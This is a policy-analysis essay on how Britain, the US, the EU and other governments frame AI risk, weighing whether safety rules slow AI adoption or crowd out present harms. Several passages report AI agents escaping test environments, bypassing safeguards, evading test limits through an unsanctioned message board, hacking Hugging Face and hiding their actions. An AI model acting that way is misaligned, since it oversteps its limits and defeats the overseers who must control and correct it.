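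The committee attributed the neglect of these harms to the government's focus on the economic benefits of AI, although it said the government had taken important steps against some risks, "especially around national security". This is a version of the agenda claim that blames economic policy instead of existential risk. If the committee is right, economic policy is the main reason the government has neglected people whom cameras scan in the street. The remark about national security gives some support to a narrower claim, that ministers attend to the dramatic risks of AI first. But ministers can worry about cyberattacks and weapons without believing that AI could cause extinction.

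After the government missed its 14 November deadline to reply, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), from civil society groups and experts, suggested that the silence might reflect an approach that "systematically overlooks" human rights. The government replied on 20 November, and a six-day delay is weak evidence of neglect. The content of the reply is better evidence of the government's approach. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the reply emphasised the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators, whereas the committee had called the present arrangement patchy and confused.

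The committee claimed only that its proposals need not compromise the use of AI for growth, "where it can be done safely". That condition matters because a ban on emotion-reading software would reduce adoption on purpose, and a hospital would get a high-risk system later if it had to wait for approval. The committee could answer that the banned uses were never beneficial and that the approval process would catch some harmful systems. It also quoted a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." This is a judgement about which growth is worth having, so it could be correct even if the proposals slowed growth.

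### *Guardrails for growth*

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the bolder claim that AI needs safeguards to spread at all. On 13 October 2026 it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry the next day. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

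The first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. Its summary covers the recent incidents in one sentence, stating that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Two other sources probably describe some of these incidents in more detail. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from the chair of the Commons science committee, describes how several OpenAI agents got round their test limits in July by communicating through an unsanctioned message board before they hacked Hugging Face. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports of agents conducting cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

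In its summary, the committee's central judgement is that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that Britain has no legislative framework for them. The summary does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or mention extinction. In the opening chapter, the committee cites the head of MI5 on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. It also warns that misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks may outpace efforts to understand and limit them. The committee was therefore worried about catastrophic risk, and about the sort of behaviour that features in arguments for existential risk, but it took no position on whether humanity might die out.

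It identified ten gaps in the British framework:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent verifies developers' claims about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
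6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy.
9. Rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The members thought that filling these gaps might take five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They said that each has limitations on its own. Rules for known risks miss dangers that nobody foresaw. A general duty might cover those dangers, but firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. A convention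 could cover those firms, but it would need both countries' agreement.

Other committees had asked for much of this. The Lords committee of 2024 wanted mandatory tests and a power to stop release, though it called fear of extinction exaggerated. The human rights committee complained that regulators could not test systems before release or block them. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm. They do have to divide their time, but a power to inspect models before release could help with both, since inspectors could check for discrimination and for dangerous knowledge of biology.

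### Will AI spread only if people trust it?

*Guardrails for growth* argues that safeguards are a condition of AI adoption rather than an obstacle to it. According to the paper, Britain benefits from AI only if the technology spreads through the economy and society, which "will not happen if AI is not trusted". It adds that recent incidents have damaged trust and that managing the risks better would restore it.

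The committee gave little evidence for this in its summary and opening chapter. The first chapter's sentence about the need for trust has no footnote, although the claims on either side of it do. In the summary, the committee says that incidents have damaged trust, but it gives no measure of trust before and after them. It also doesn't compare firms, industries or countries that had stronger safeguards with those that didn't. The incidents are good evidence that safeguards failed, but they don't show that any firm put off buying AI software.

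The committee also made both a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. It wrote in the summary that AI will not spread without trust, and in the first chapter that AI's benefits "will only be optimised" with it. The stronger version is doubtful because people use many things they distrust, such as commuters who think badly of a train company but have no better way to get to work. The weaker version is easier to believe but supports much less, since nearly any improvement in AI would help to optimise its benefits.

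The committee's own account of Chinese models is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the claim. It observed that developers in China increasingly publish their models' weights, and that these models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It also said that their low cost and ease of access will probably accelerate adoption around the world. If cheap models with few controls can spread quickly, trust based on safeguards can't be a strict condition of adoption. The committee could reply that individuals and small firms will take what is cheap, while hospitals and banks will wait for something they can defend to a regulator. Researchers could test that more precise claim with adoption figures for different industries.

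Another difficulty is that most of the ten gaps concern the development and release of frontier models. A hospital choosing software to read chest scans would not obviously trust it more because OpenAI has to report a containment failure. Mandatory reporting might even reduce trust at first, since the public would hear about more incidents. A safeguard can make AI safer for years before it increases people's confidence, and it may never do so if they don't notice it.

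The argument is stronger for liability and independent verification. BT's Zoë Webster told the Lords committee in 2023 that uncertainty about who is liable for a faulty model limited adoption. A law that settled liability would remove a specific reason for a company like BT to wait, and an independent check would help buyers who cannot examine a model themselves. Neither effect depends on how the public feels about AI in general. This is probably the best case for calling safeguards a condition of adoption, but it applies to two of the ten gaps and still needs figures on how many buyers would stop waiting.

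Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed frightening messages for putting people off AI, whereas the committee blamed things that AI agents had done. If the committee is right, that weakens a simple version of the claim that warnings delay adoption, and asking scientists to speak more cheerfully will not restore trust. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because most people learn about an escaped agent from somebody who is warning them about it.

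### The prime minister's tipping point

Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in the summer of 2026, gave the government's most serious public account of the risk on 30 November, when he answered questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of select committees. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his view that AI may soon reach a "dangerous tipping point" at which it improves itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

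AISI had written to Burnham the day before in more careful terms. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records him reading out a passage in which the institute said that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. AISI warned that this could cause significant harm, but gave no probability and did not mention extinction in the passage. Burnham also described a danger that already existed, saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone than in the previous six months combined.

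He asked for international agreement on four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

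Burnham did not treat this as a reason to use less AI. He told the chairs that he did not want to create a sense that "all is doom", and he expected huge gains for society within ten years in productivity, health research and other areas. The new Cabinet committee he will chair is meant both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage it safely. So at least in what they say, British ministers have combined fear of losing control of AI with enthusiasm for adopting it.

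### Why there is still no bill

Rough notes that Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto and made a similar commitment in the 2024 King's Speech. In June 2026 a peer complained in a Lords debate that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating over AI safety because they feared impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Byrne's committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

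At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan sounded less open to a law. Breese reports that he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told a reporter that the copyright claim overstated English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but this is not a ban. Copyright law that deters training in Britain also would not stop a British firm from using a model trained in California, so Narayan's argument is about developing AI and has little to do with adopting it.

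Burnham told the Liaison Committee that international principles should come before further national legislation. He acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, does not fully deal with AI's wider problems. Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for an AI bill.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a more specific reason on 6 December, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to the frontier models if it passed a law. He thought a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the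 terms for AI sold in Britain. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

In its November report, the committee holds that a safety law makes buyers more willing to use AI, while Reynolds thinks it could make developers less willing to supply it. Both could be right, and the overall effect on adoption would then depend on which effect was larger. Reynolds's argument depends on how much developers want British customers and how costly the tests would be. The reports of his interview mention no developer that had threatened to leave, but a company might reasonably delay a British launch if testing took months. His concern applies only to new models, unless the law covered older ones too.

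His reasoning is also the opposite of the claim that attention to existential risk slows the beneficial adoption of AI. Concern about access to AI held back a law on extreme risk in the same week that the prime minister warned of a tipping point.

The table sets the documents side by side on harms, likelihood, adoption and requests.

| Document | Harms it puts first | Chance of catastrophe | Safety and adoption | Main request |
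|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords AI committee, 2018 | Control of data, prejudice | Warned of sensational coverage | Trust needed | Ethical code, no general AI law |
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2023–24 | Bias, privacy | Possible, listed last of twelve | Trust needed | AI bill (2023), readiness to legislate (2024) |
| Frontier AI papers, 2023 | Harms to society | Could not rule it out; many experts thought it very unlikely | Not their focus | Discussion at the summit |
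| *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025 | Falling behind other countries | Not its subject | Good rules help, ineffective ones hinder | Computing power, skills, public sector use |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of redress | No estimate in its summary | Compatible, where use is safe | AI bill and a single regulator |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026 | Escaped agents, misuse, loss of control | No estimate in its summary | Safety a condition of adoption | Laws to fill ten gaps |
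| Burnham and Reynolds, late 2026 | Loss of human control, cyberattacks | Tipping point near; AISI "highly uncertain" | Public confidence needed, but a national law could cost access | G20 compact before any bill |

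## How have other governments framed AI risk?

Jonathan Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to American models if it passed a safety law, so American views of AI risk could affect British hospitals. American officials have written about superintelligence for at least ten years but have mostly declined to base policy on it, for reasons that have changed over time. The European Union wrote some of the same fears into law, but it placed the duties that address them on developers and gave the people who use AI a different set. Australia and Canada have complained since 2025 about too much caution, by which they usually mean ordinary regulation.

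### The White House report of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the last months of the Obama administration, after five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comments. Officials described how an intelligent system might design a better one, which might do the same, until nobody could understand or control the result and, at worst, humans would be extinct. They concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

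The officials held this view partly because they agreed with experts in private industry that general AI, a system at least as capable as a person at every cognitive task, was at least decades away. The covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. The officials knew that forecasts about AI go wrong, but all their examples were of forecasts that were too optimistic. For instance, Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

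They also argued that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not superintelligence was a real danger. They wanted it to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already posed, and to fund research on more capable systems and how to manage them.

Unlike the Lords committee's argument in 2024, the American argument doesn't depend on the premise that concern about extinction distracts people. If the American argument is right, ministers would write the same rules whether or not they feared extinction. The fear could then neither delay a hospital's use of AI nor displace a rule against bias, which would undermine both the delay claim and the agenda claim as far as policy is concerned.

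But the overlap shrinks as systems become more capable. People who expect to lose control of a frontier model have much more reason to want a power to halt its training than people who worry only about biased diagnosis. In 2016 nobody had a model worth halting, but by late 2026 agents had escaped from testing. The 20-year forecast has ten years left and, given how quickly models have improved, looks much less likely to hold than it did.

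People who worried about superintelligence disagreed about the White House report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, was pleased that officials wanted research on longer-term capabilities, and called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected that the report compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing, and suspected that officials had played down the impact to avoid alarming the public. According to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, President Obama told *Wired* that most people were worried about losing their jobs to a machine, not about the singularity.

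The officials worried about slow adoption, but they discussed it in connection with ordinary product rules. Where a regulation threatened to slow the adoption of beneficial innovations, they wanted policymakers to look for ways to lower its cost without reducing safety or market fairness. Their examples were self-driving cars and drones, which can injure people in crashes.

### From safety to opportunity

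President Biden's 2023 executive order told federal agencies to oversee AI through regulation, guidance to industry and international cooperation. His administration saw this as compatible with growth. Vice President Kamala Harris had represented the United States at the Bletchley summit. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) praised a separate order on building data centres and said it was "imperative" that the country remain the global leader if her vision of AI in the public interest was to come true.

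In December 2024, a task force of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, published a report with 89 recommendations. The task force did not think Congress could settle AI policy with a single law. It wanted Congress to proceed step by step and leave most oversight to the regulators who already knew each industry, much as the British white paper had proposed in 2023. It treated protecting against harm and promoting innovation as joint aims.

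Vance's speech in Paris two months later was a sharper break. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry as it was taking off. He also said that when a large established firm asks for safety rules, governments should wonder whether the rules would protect the public or the firm. This worry about regulatory capture could be justified whether or not AI is dangerous. Vance also complained that European laws on data protection and online content imposed heavy costs on smaller companies. Those laws may well slow adoption, but legislators did not write them out of fear of extinction.

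The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. A 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, summarised it as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave AI-powered medical diagnostics as an example of what was at stake. He said agencies had to create "a regulatory environment where these technologies can thrive", as GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure* reported.

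Unlike most documents in this debate, the plan gave reasons for slow adoption. It named large, established organisations as the main bottleneck and healthcare as an especially slow sector. It attributed the slowness to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. Distrust could include fear of extinction, although the plan did not say so. The lack of standards is a reason to do more about risk, and BT's Zoë Webster made a similar complaint to the Lords committee.

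The plan also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. It called for the government to test how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and weapons, and it told the federal standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Some present harms therefore lost their place on the federal agenda in 2025 because the administration objected politically to including them, and that objection did not depend on concern about extinction.

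### Trump and "Super Intelligence"

President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026 (Associated Press, "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...", September 2026). He came closer to making an argument at the United Nations eight days later, when he said that the people who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years were "the same people" now predicting that AI would kill everyone (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

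Trump dismissed warnings about AI by citing a failed climate prediction, but he misdescribed the prediction. The 2018 UN report he had in mind said that warming might pass an agreed threshold in about 12 years, as Borenstein points out, not that everyone would be dead. Even if the report had been wrong, an error by climate scientists would be very weak evidence about whether computer scientists can control an AI system. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticised both Trump and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had warned of "killer robots". He thought Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a non-issue, when the useful debate was about which mechanisms provide control.

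On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, this applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words.

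The order gave "super intelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI, so it did not change which systems federal law covers. That definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. In federal correspondence, the new term therefore applies even to spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

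Trump said he renamed AI because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

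If Politico was right, the order is based on something like the delay claim, that how people talk about AI affects how readily they accept it. That is plausible, but a vote among the president's followers can't test it. The new name might backfire, because people who fear extinction use "superintelligence" for the system they fear. The name also makes that fear harder to discuss in federal documents, because one term now covers both software that reads scans and a machine that could overpower humanity.

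The renaming also creates problems for adopters, though probably small ones. Wiley's lawyers warn of complications if federal language diverges from state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Census Bureau has also had to reword the question about AI in its business survey.

The White House announced an agreement with industry on the same day. The signatories included the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Political Wire's summary of the coverage describes the agreement as a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation. A pact that is only morally binding gives regulators no power to delay a product. Vance used the occasion to say that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive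 order and industry accord*).

But the administration did act on dangerous models. A June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a section on "secure frontier model deployment" and gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the main civilian cyber agency 60 days to act on it. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, "Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...", October 2026). Both measures gave security officials responsibility for the most capable models, as Britain had done when it renamed AISI.

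By November Trump sounded less dismissive. In "Trump says AI risks can be managed..." (November 2026), Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations..." (November 2026). These remarks are consistent if he wants safeguards with only light binding rules or none. But accepting guardrails is harder to reconcile with the view that the danger is a hoax.

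### What state committees left out

While federal policy shifted back and forth, many states set up committees to study AI. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched all 50 states for these committees, using up to 64 combinations of search terms per state. They found committees in 31 states and published reports from 18. The reports were 5 to 100 pages long, and nearly all dated from 2023 to 2025.

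The researchers sorted the reports' subject matter into nine areas, such as health, education and transport. In each area, they scored each report's discussion of benefits 0 if absent, 1 if brief and 2 if substantial, and scored risks the same way. With 18 reports, an area could score at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The committees described benefits in agriculture but mentioned no risks.

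The researchers then compared the committees' risks with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database that draws on 65 documents from the research literature. Discrimination appeared in 61 per cent of the committee reports and 63 per cent of the literature. The committee reports gave more attention than the literature to systems that work worse for some groups. But none of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48 per cent of the literature. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in about 17 per cent of the reports, compared with 57 per cent of the literature.

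This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The repository collects documents written to classify AI risks, so they are bound to mention more of them than a committee report on jobs and public services, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. Counting mentions also gives a passing remark the same weight as a chapter. Nearly all the reports came out before AI agents escaped in summer 2026, and a committee writing today might be more worried. Still, zero out of 18 is a striking result for a risk that world leaders had already held a summit about.

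Slowing or refusing adoption was "largely absent" from the reports as an option. Fifteen of the 18 committees listed responsible governance as an aim, but they generally assumed that AI was coming and asked how to manage it. New Jersey's committee considered whether the state should wait until generative AI was better understood, and decided that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Of the 35 outsiders who informed its work, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. This mix may help explain why few people advocated waiting, although the committee could have reached the same view without the outsiders.

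The state reports fit neither claim well. Fear of extinction can't have led these committees to recommend slower adoption, since they did not express that fear and mostly did not consider slowing down. But a hospital in New Jersey might have picked up the fear from newspapers, and a study of committee reports would not detect that.

On the agenda claim, the researchers found that the committees discussed present harms briefly and vaguely, often recommending little more than further study, even though they didn't talk about runaway AI. Such talk might have made the discussion of present harms even weaker, but an interest in economic growth and better public services seems to have been enough to keep it short.

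### Which European duties reach a hospital?

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, deals with extreme risks and present harms through largely separate sets of duties. The duties on "systemic risk" fall on the developers of the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

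European legislators defined systemic risk broadly enough to include discrimination and disinformation as well as weapons. Their explanatory text mentions systems that copy themselves and difficulty keeping AI aligned with human intentions, both central to arguments about existential risk. But the largest harm it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists four systemic risks that developers should always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. European law therefore addresses early steps that could lead to human extinction without describing extinction itself.

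The "high-risk" duties apply to particular uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment. Most of the duties fall on the company that supplies the system, which must manage risks, check its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Users have duties too. An employer that sorts job applications with AI must follow the supplier's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell workers about it. For some uses, public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using the system.

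A hospital in Lyon that buys a chest-scan reader would therefore face the high-risk duties directly. The systemic-risk duties would affect it only if the product depended on a very large model whose developer had raised its price or withheld it from Europe because of them. Developers do sometimes withhold products. Apple kept its AI features from European iPhone users in 2024, but it blamed the EU's competition rules for digital markets, not concerns about catastrophic risk.

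If European regulation slows adoption, the more likely cause is the duties aimed at present harms, because they apply to far more organisations and apply when AI is used. This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint. Someone who wants hospitals to buy AI faster has more reason to object to rules about biased hiring and faulty diagnosis than to rules about loss of control, though the rules about hiring and diagnosis may also be more valuable to patients and job applicants.

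The European Commission acted on roughly this view in November 2025, when it proposed to simplify the EU's digital laws. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The Commission wanted them to start only once technical standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. In 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament backed those later dates but preferred to make them fixed start dates, whether or not the standards were ready. The duties on systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place.

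The Commission defended the postponement on the grounds that the bodies writing the standards were late, and that several governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law. Without standards, a company can't be sure what will satisfy the regulator, so it may spend too much on compliance or delay the product. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but postponement doesn't remove the uncertainty, and a cautious hospital might wait longer. Meanwhile, job applicants rejected by biased software have less protection.

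Europe has thus delayed protection against present harms while keeping duties that cover extreme risks. It would probably have acted in the same order without any concern about superintelligence. The Commission's stated reasons for the delay were cost and readiness, and regulating a handful of developers costs less than regulating many thousands of employers and hospitals. A supporter of the agenda claim could still cite the delay as evidence.

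### Australia, Canada and India

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, estimated in an interim report of August 2025 that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It recommended that the government pause its plans for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. The commission argued that new rules specific to AI should be a last resort, because badly designed ones could discourage investment and adoption.

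The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of what the guardrails would have cost. Their opportunity cost would be the part of that benefit they prevented or delayed, minus the harms they avoided. The figure does show why an economist might want strong reasons before slowing AI down. The government dropped its plan for separate guardrails in December 2025, shortly after announcing an AI safety institute. Like Britain, it was willing to study the most capable models while requiring less of the businesses that use AI.

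Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said in June 2025 that the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit. Of the governments discussed here, Canada's came closest to claiming that attention to risk itself delays adoption, because Solomon objected to warnings as well as rules. But Canada's proposed AI law never took effect, having died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. If caution had slowed Canadian firms by June, the proposed law could have contributed only by making them expect future rules. Any other slowing would have had to come from existing law or from the warnings themselves, and we can't tell from Solomon's remark how much, if any, came from each.

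The series of AI summits began at Bletchley with an "AI Safety Summit", where participants acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in 2025, and New Delhi held the fourth summit, the "AI Impact Summit", in February 2026. The New Delhi declaration emphasised skills, economic growth, social good, and shared access to computing power and other resources, and included secure and trustworthy AI as one of several themes. India's AI guidelines from November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint".

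India's emphasis on access to AI is a serious argument about who needs it most, but it bears only indirectly on existential risk. Delaying a diagnostic tool could do much more harm in a country with too few doctors than in one with enough, though the country with too few may also have fewer inspectors to notice when the tool fails. A shortage of computing power would keep AI out of a rural clinic even if nobody had ever warned about existential risk.

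### Who pays for caution?

On 23 September 2026, France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called AI a possible risk to humanity as a whole. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both asked governments for safeguards while also praising the technology's benefits.

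Governments at a UN Security Council discussion of AI differed more over how to respond to the danger than over how to describe it. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Shang and Tan (2026) write that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. China's ambassador wanted development and security to be given equal weight. Russia's deputy ambassador thought that human control came first but that each state should decide on its own controls. Ed Miliband, for Britain, repeated his government's view that the benefits depend on regulation.

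Kratsios rejected global controls. He said worries about human control of AI were "not a reason to pause" development or to build new international structures, and he wanted allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology". He could say this without denying the danger, since someone can think that AI might escape human control and still doubt that a UN body would prevent it.

His remark also implies that caution would mean allies get American technology later. Vance had said the burden would fall on small companies, while the Australian commission was concerned about the whole economy, and the European Commission about businesses that must comply without standards. Each of these groups has something to lose. But haste can also harm people, such as a patient whose tumour a poorly tested system misses, and they are harder to represent at a summit because nobody knows in advance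 who they will be.

The most common American reason for moving fast on AI is competition with other states. The order that created the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, placed the country in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. Harris had also wanted the United States to stay ahead, and Trump made his acceptance of guardrails depend on China. China called for shared global governance at the Security Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). We can't tell from a speech whether such a call is sincere or a way to slow a rival.

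The AI race between the United States and China is mainly a reason to develop frontier models quickly. It is also a reason to adopt AI quickly where relative strength matters, as in armed forces or in industries that compete for the same customers abroad. It is a much weaker reason for hospitals to hurry. A patient in Ohio benefits from an earlier diagnosis whether or not a patient in Shanghai gets one too, and Chinese hospitals gain no advantage if an Ohio hospital takes another six months to check its software.

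## Does a focus on extinction push other harms off the agenda?

Governments neglect present harms from AI for various reasons. The Trump administration told its standards agency to drop misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk for political reasons, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights blamed the British government's neglect on its interest in economic growth. Another proposed reason is that fear of extinction takes up the attention these harms need. Anyone who argues this has to explain how worrying about the future could keep officials from dealing with fraud or biased software now.

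### How a definition can set an agenda

The best explanation of how a focus on extinction could push other harms off the agenda starts with how people define the problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts and whose concerns get political attention. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophes from future systems, a minister who wants advice on AI safety will call someone who studies those systems. The adviser will probably recommend tests for dangerous capabilities, which will produce figures on weapons and self-copying but none on how often a hiring program rejects qualified women. When the minister later asks what to do, the remedies supported by evidence will be for catastrophes, even if nobody decided that discrimination was unimportant.

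How the Hugging Face break-in is described can affect which experts officials consult and what remedy they choose. Ball (2026) complains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that news reports widely said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". An official who accepts that description will see the problem as machine behaviour and turn to researchers who study how to control AI. Ball prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. On Mitchell's account the problem is a careless company, so the relevant experts are security auditors and lawyers, and the remedy might be an inspection or a fine.

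Both descriptions could be accurate. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention, but this isn't very comforting when the agents tried to hide what they had done. Still, he is right that "gone rogue" draws attention away from the company.

Each step of this mechanism is plausible, but we can't infer from that how strong the effect is. Ministers take advice from many people, and a regulator with a legal duty to deal with discrimination keeps that duty however people define "AI safety".

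### From 2016 to autumn 2026

The complaint predates ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi connect it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo about a blind spot in AI research. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) quotes a humanities scholar who found superintelligence easy to talk about but doubted that it was "where the greatest risk lies".

The complaint sharpened in 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Nature*'s editors called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the question had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender objected that too much AI research came from corporate labs or from academics with disproportionate industry funding. They wanted policy to rest on relevant science,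 so their complaint was partly about who counts as an expert.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lennard found it suspicious that the heads of AI companies issued similar warnings just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. The timing may have suited them, but that opposition had grown despite three years of public warnings about extinction, which suggests that the warnings don't distract people very effectively.

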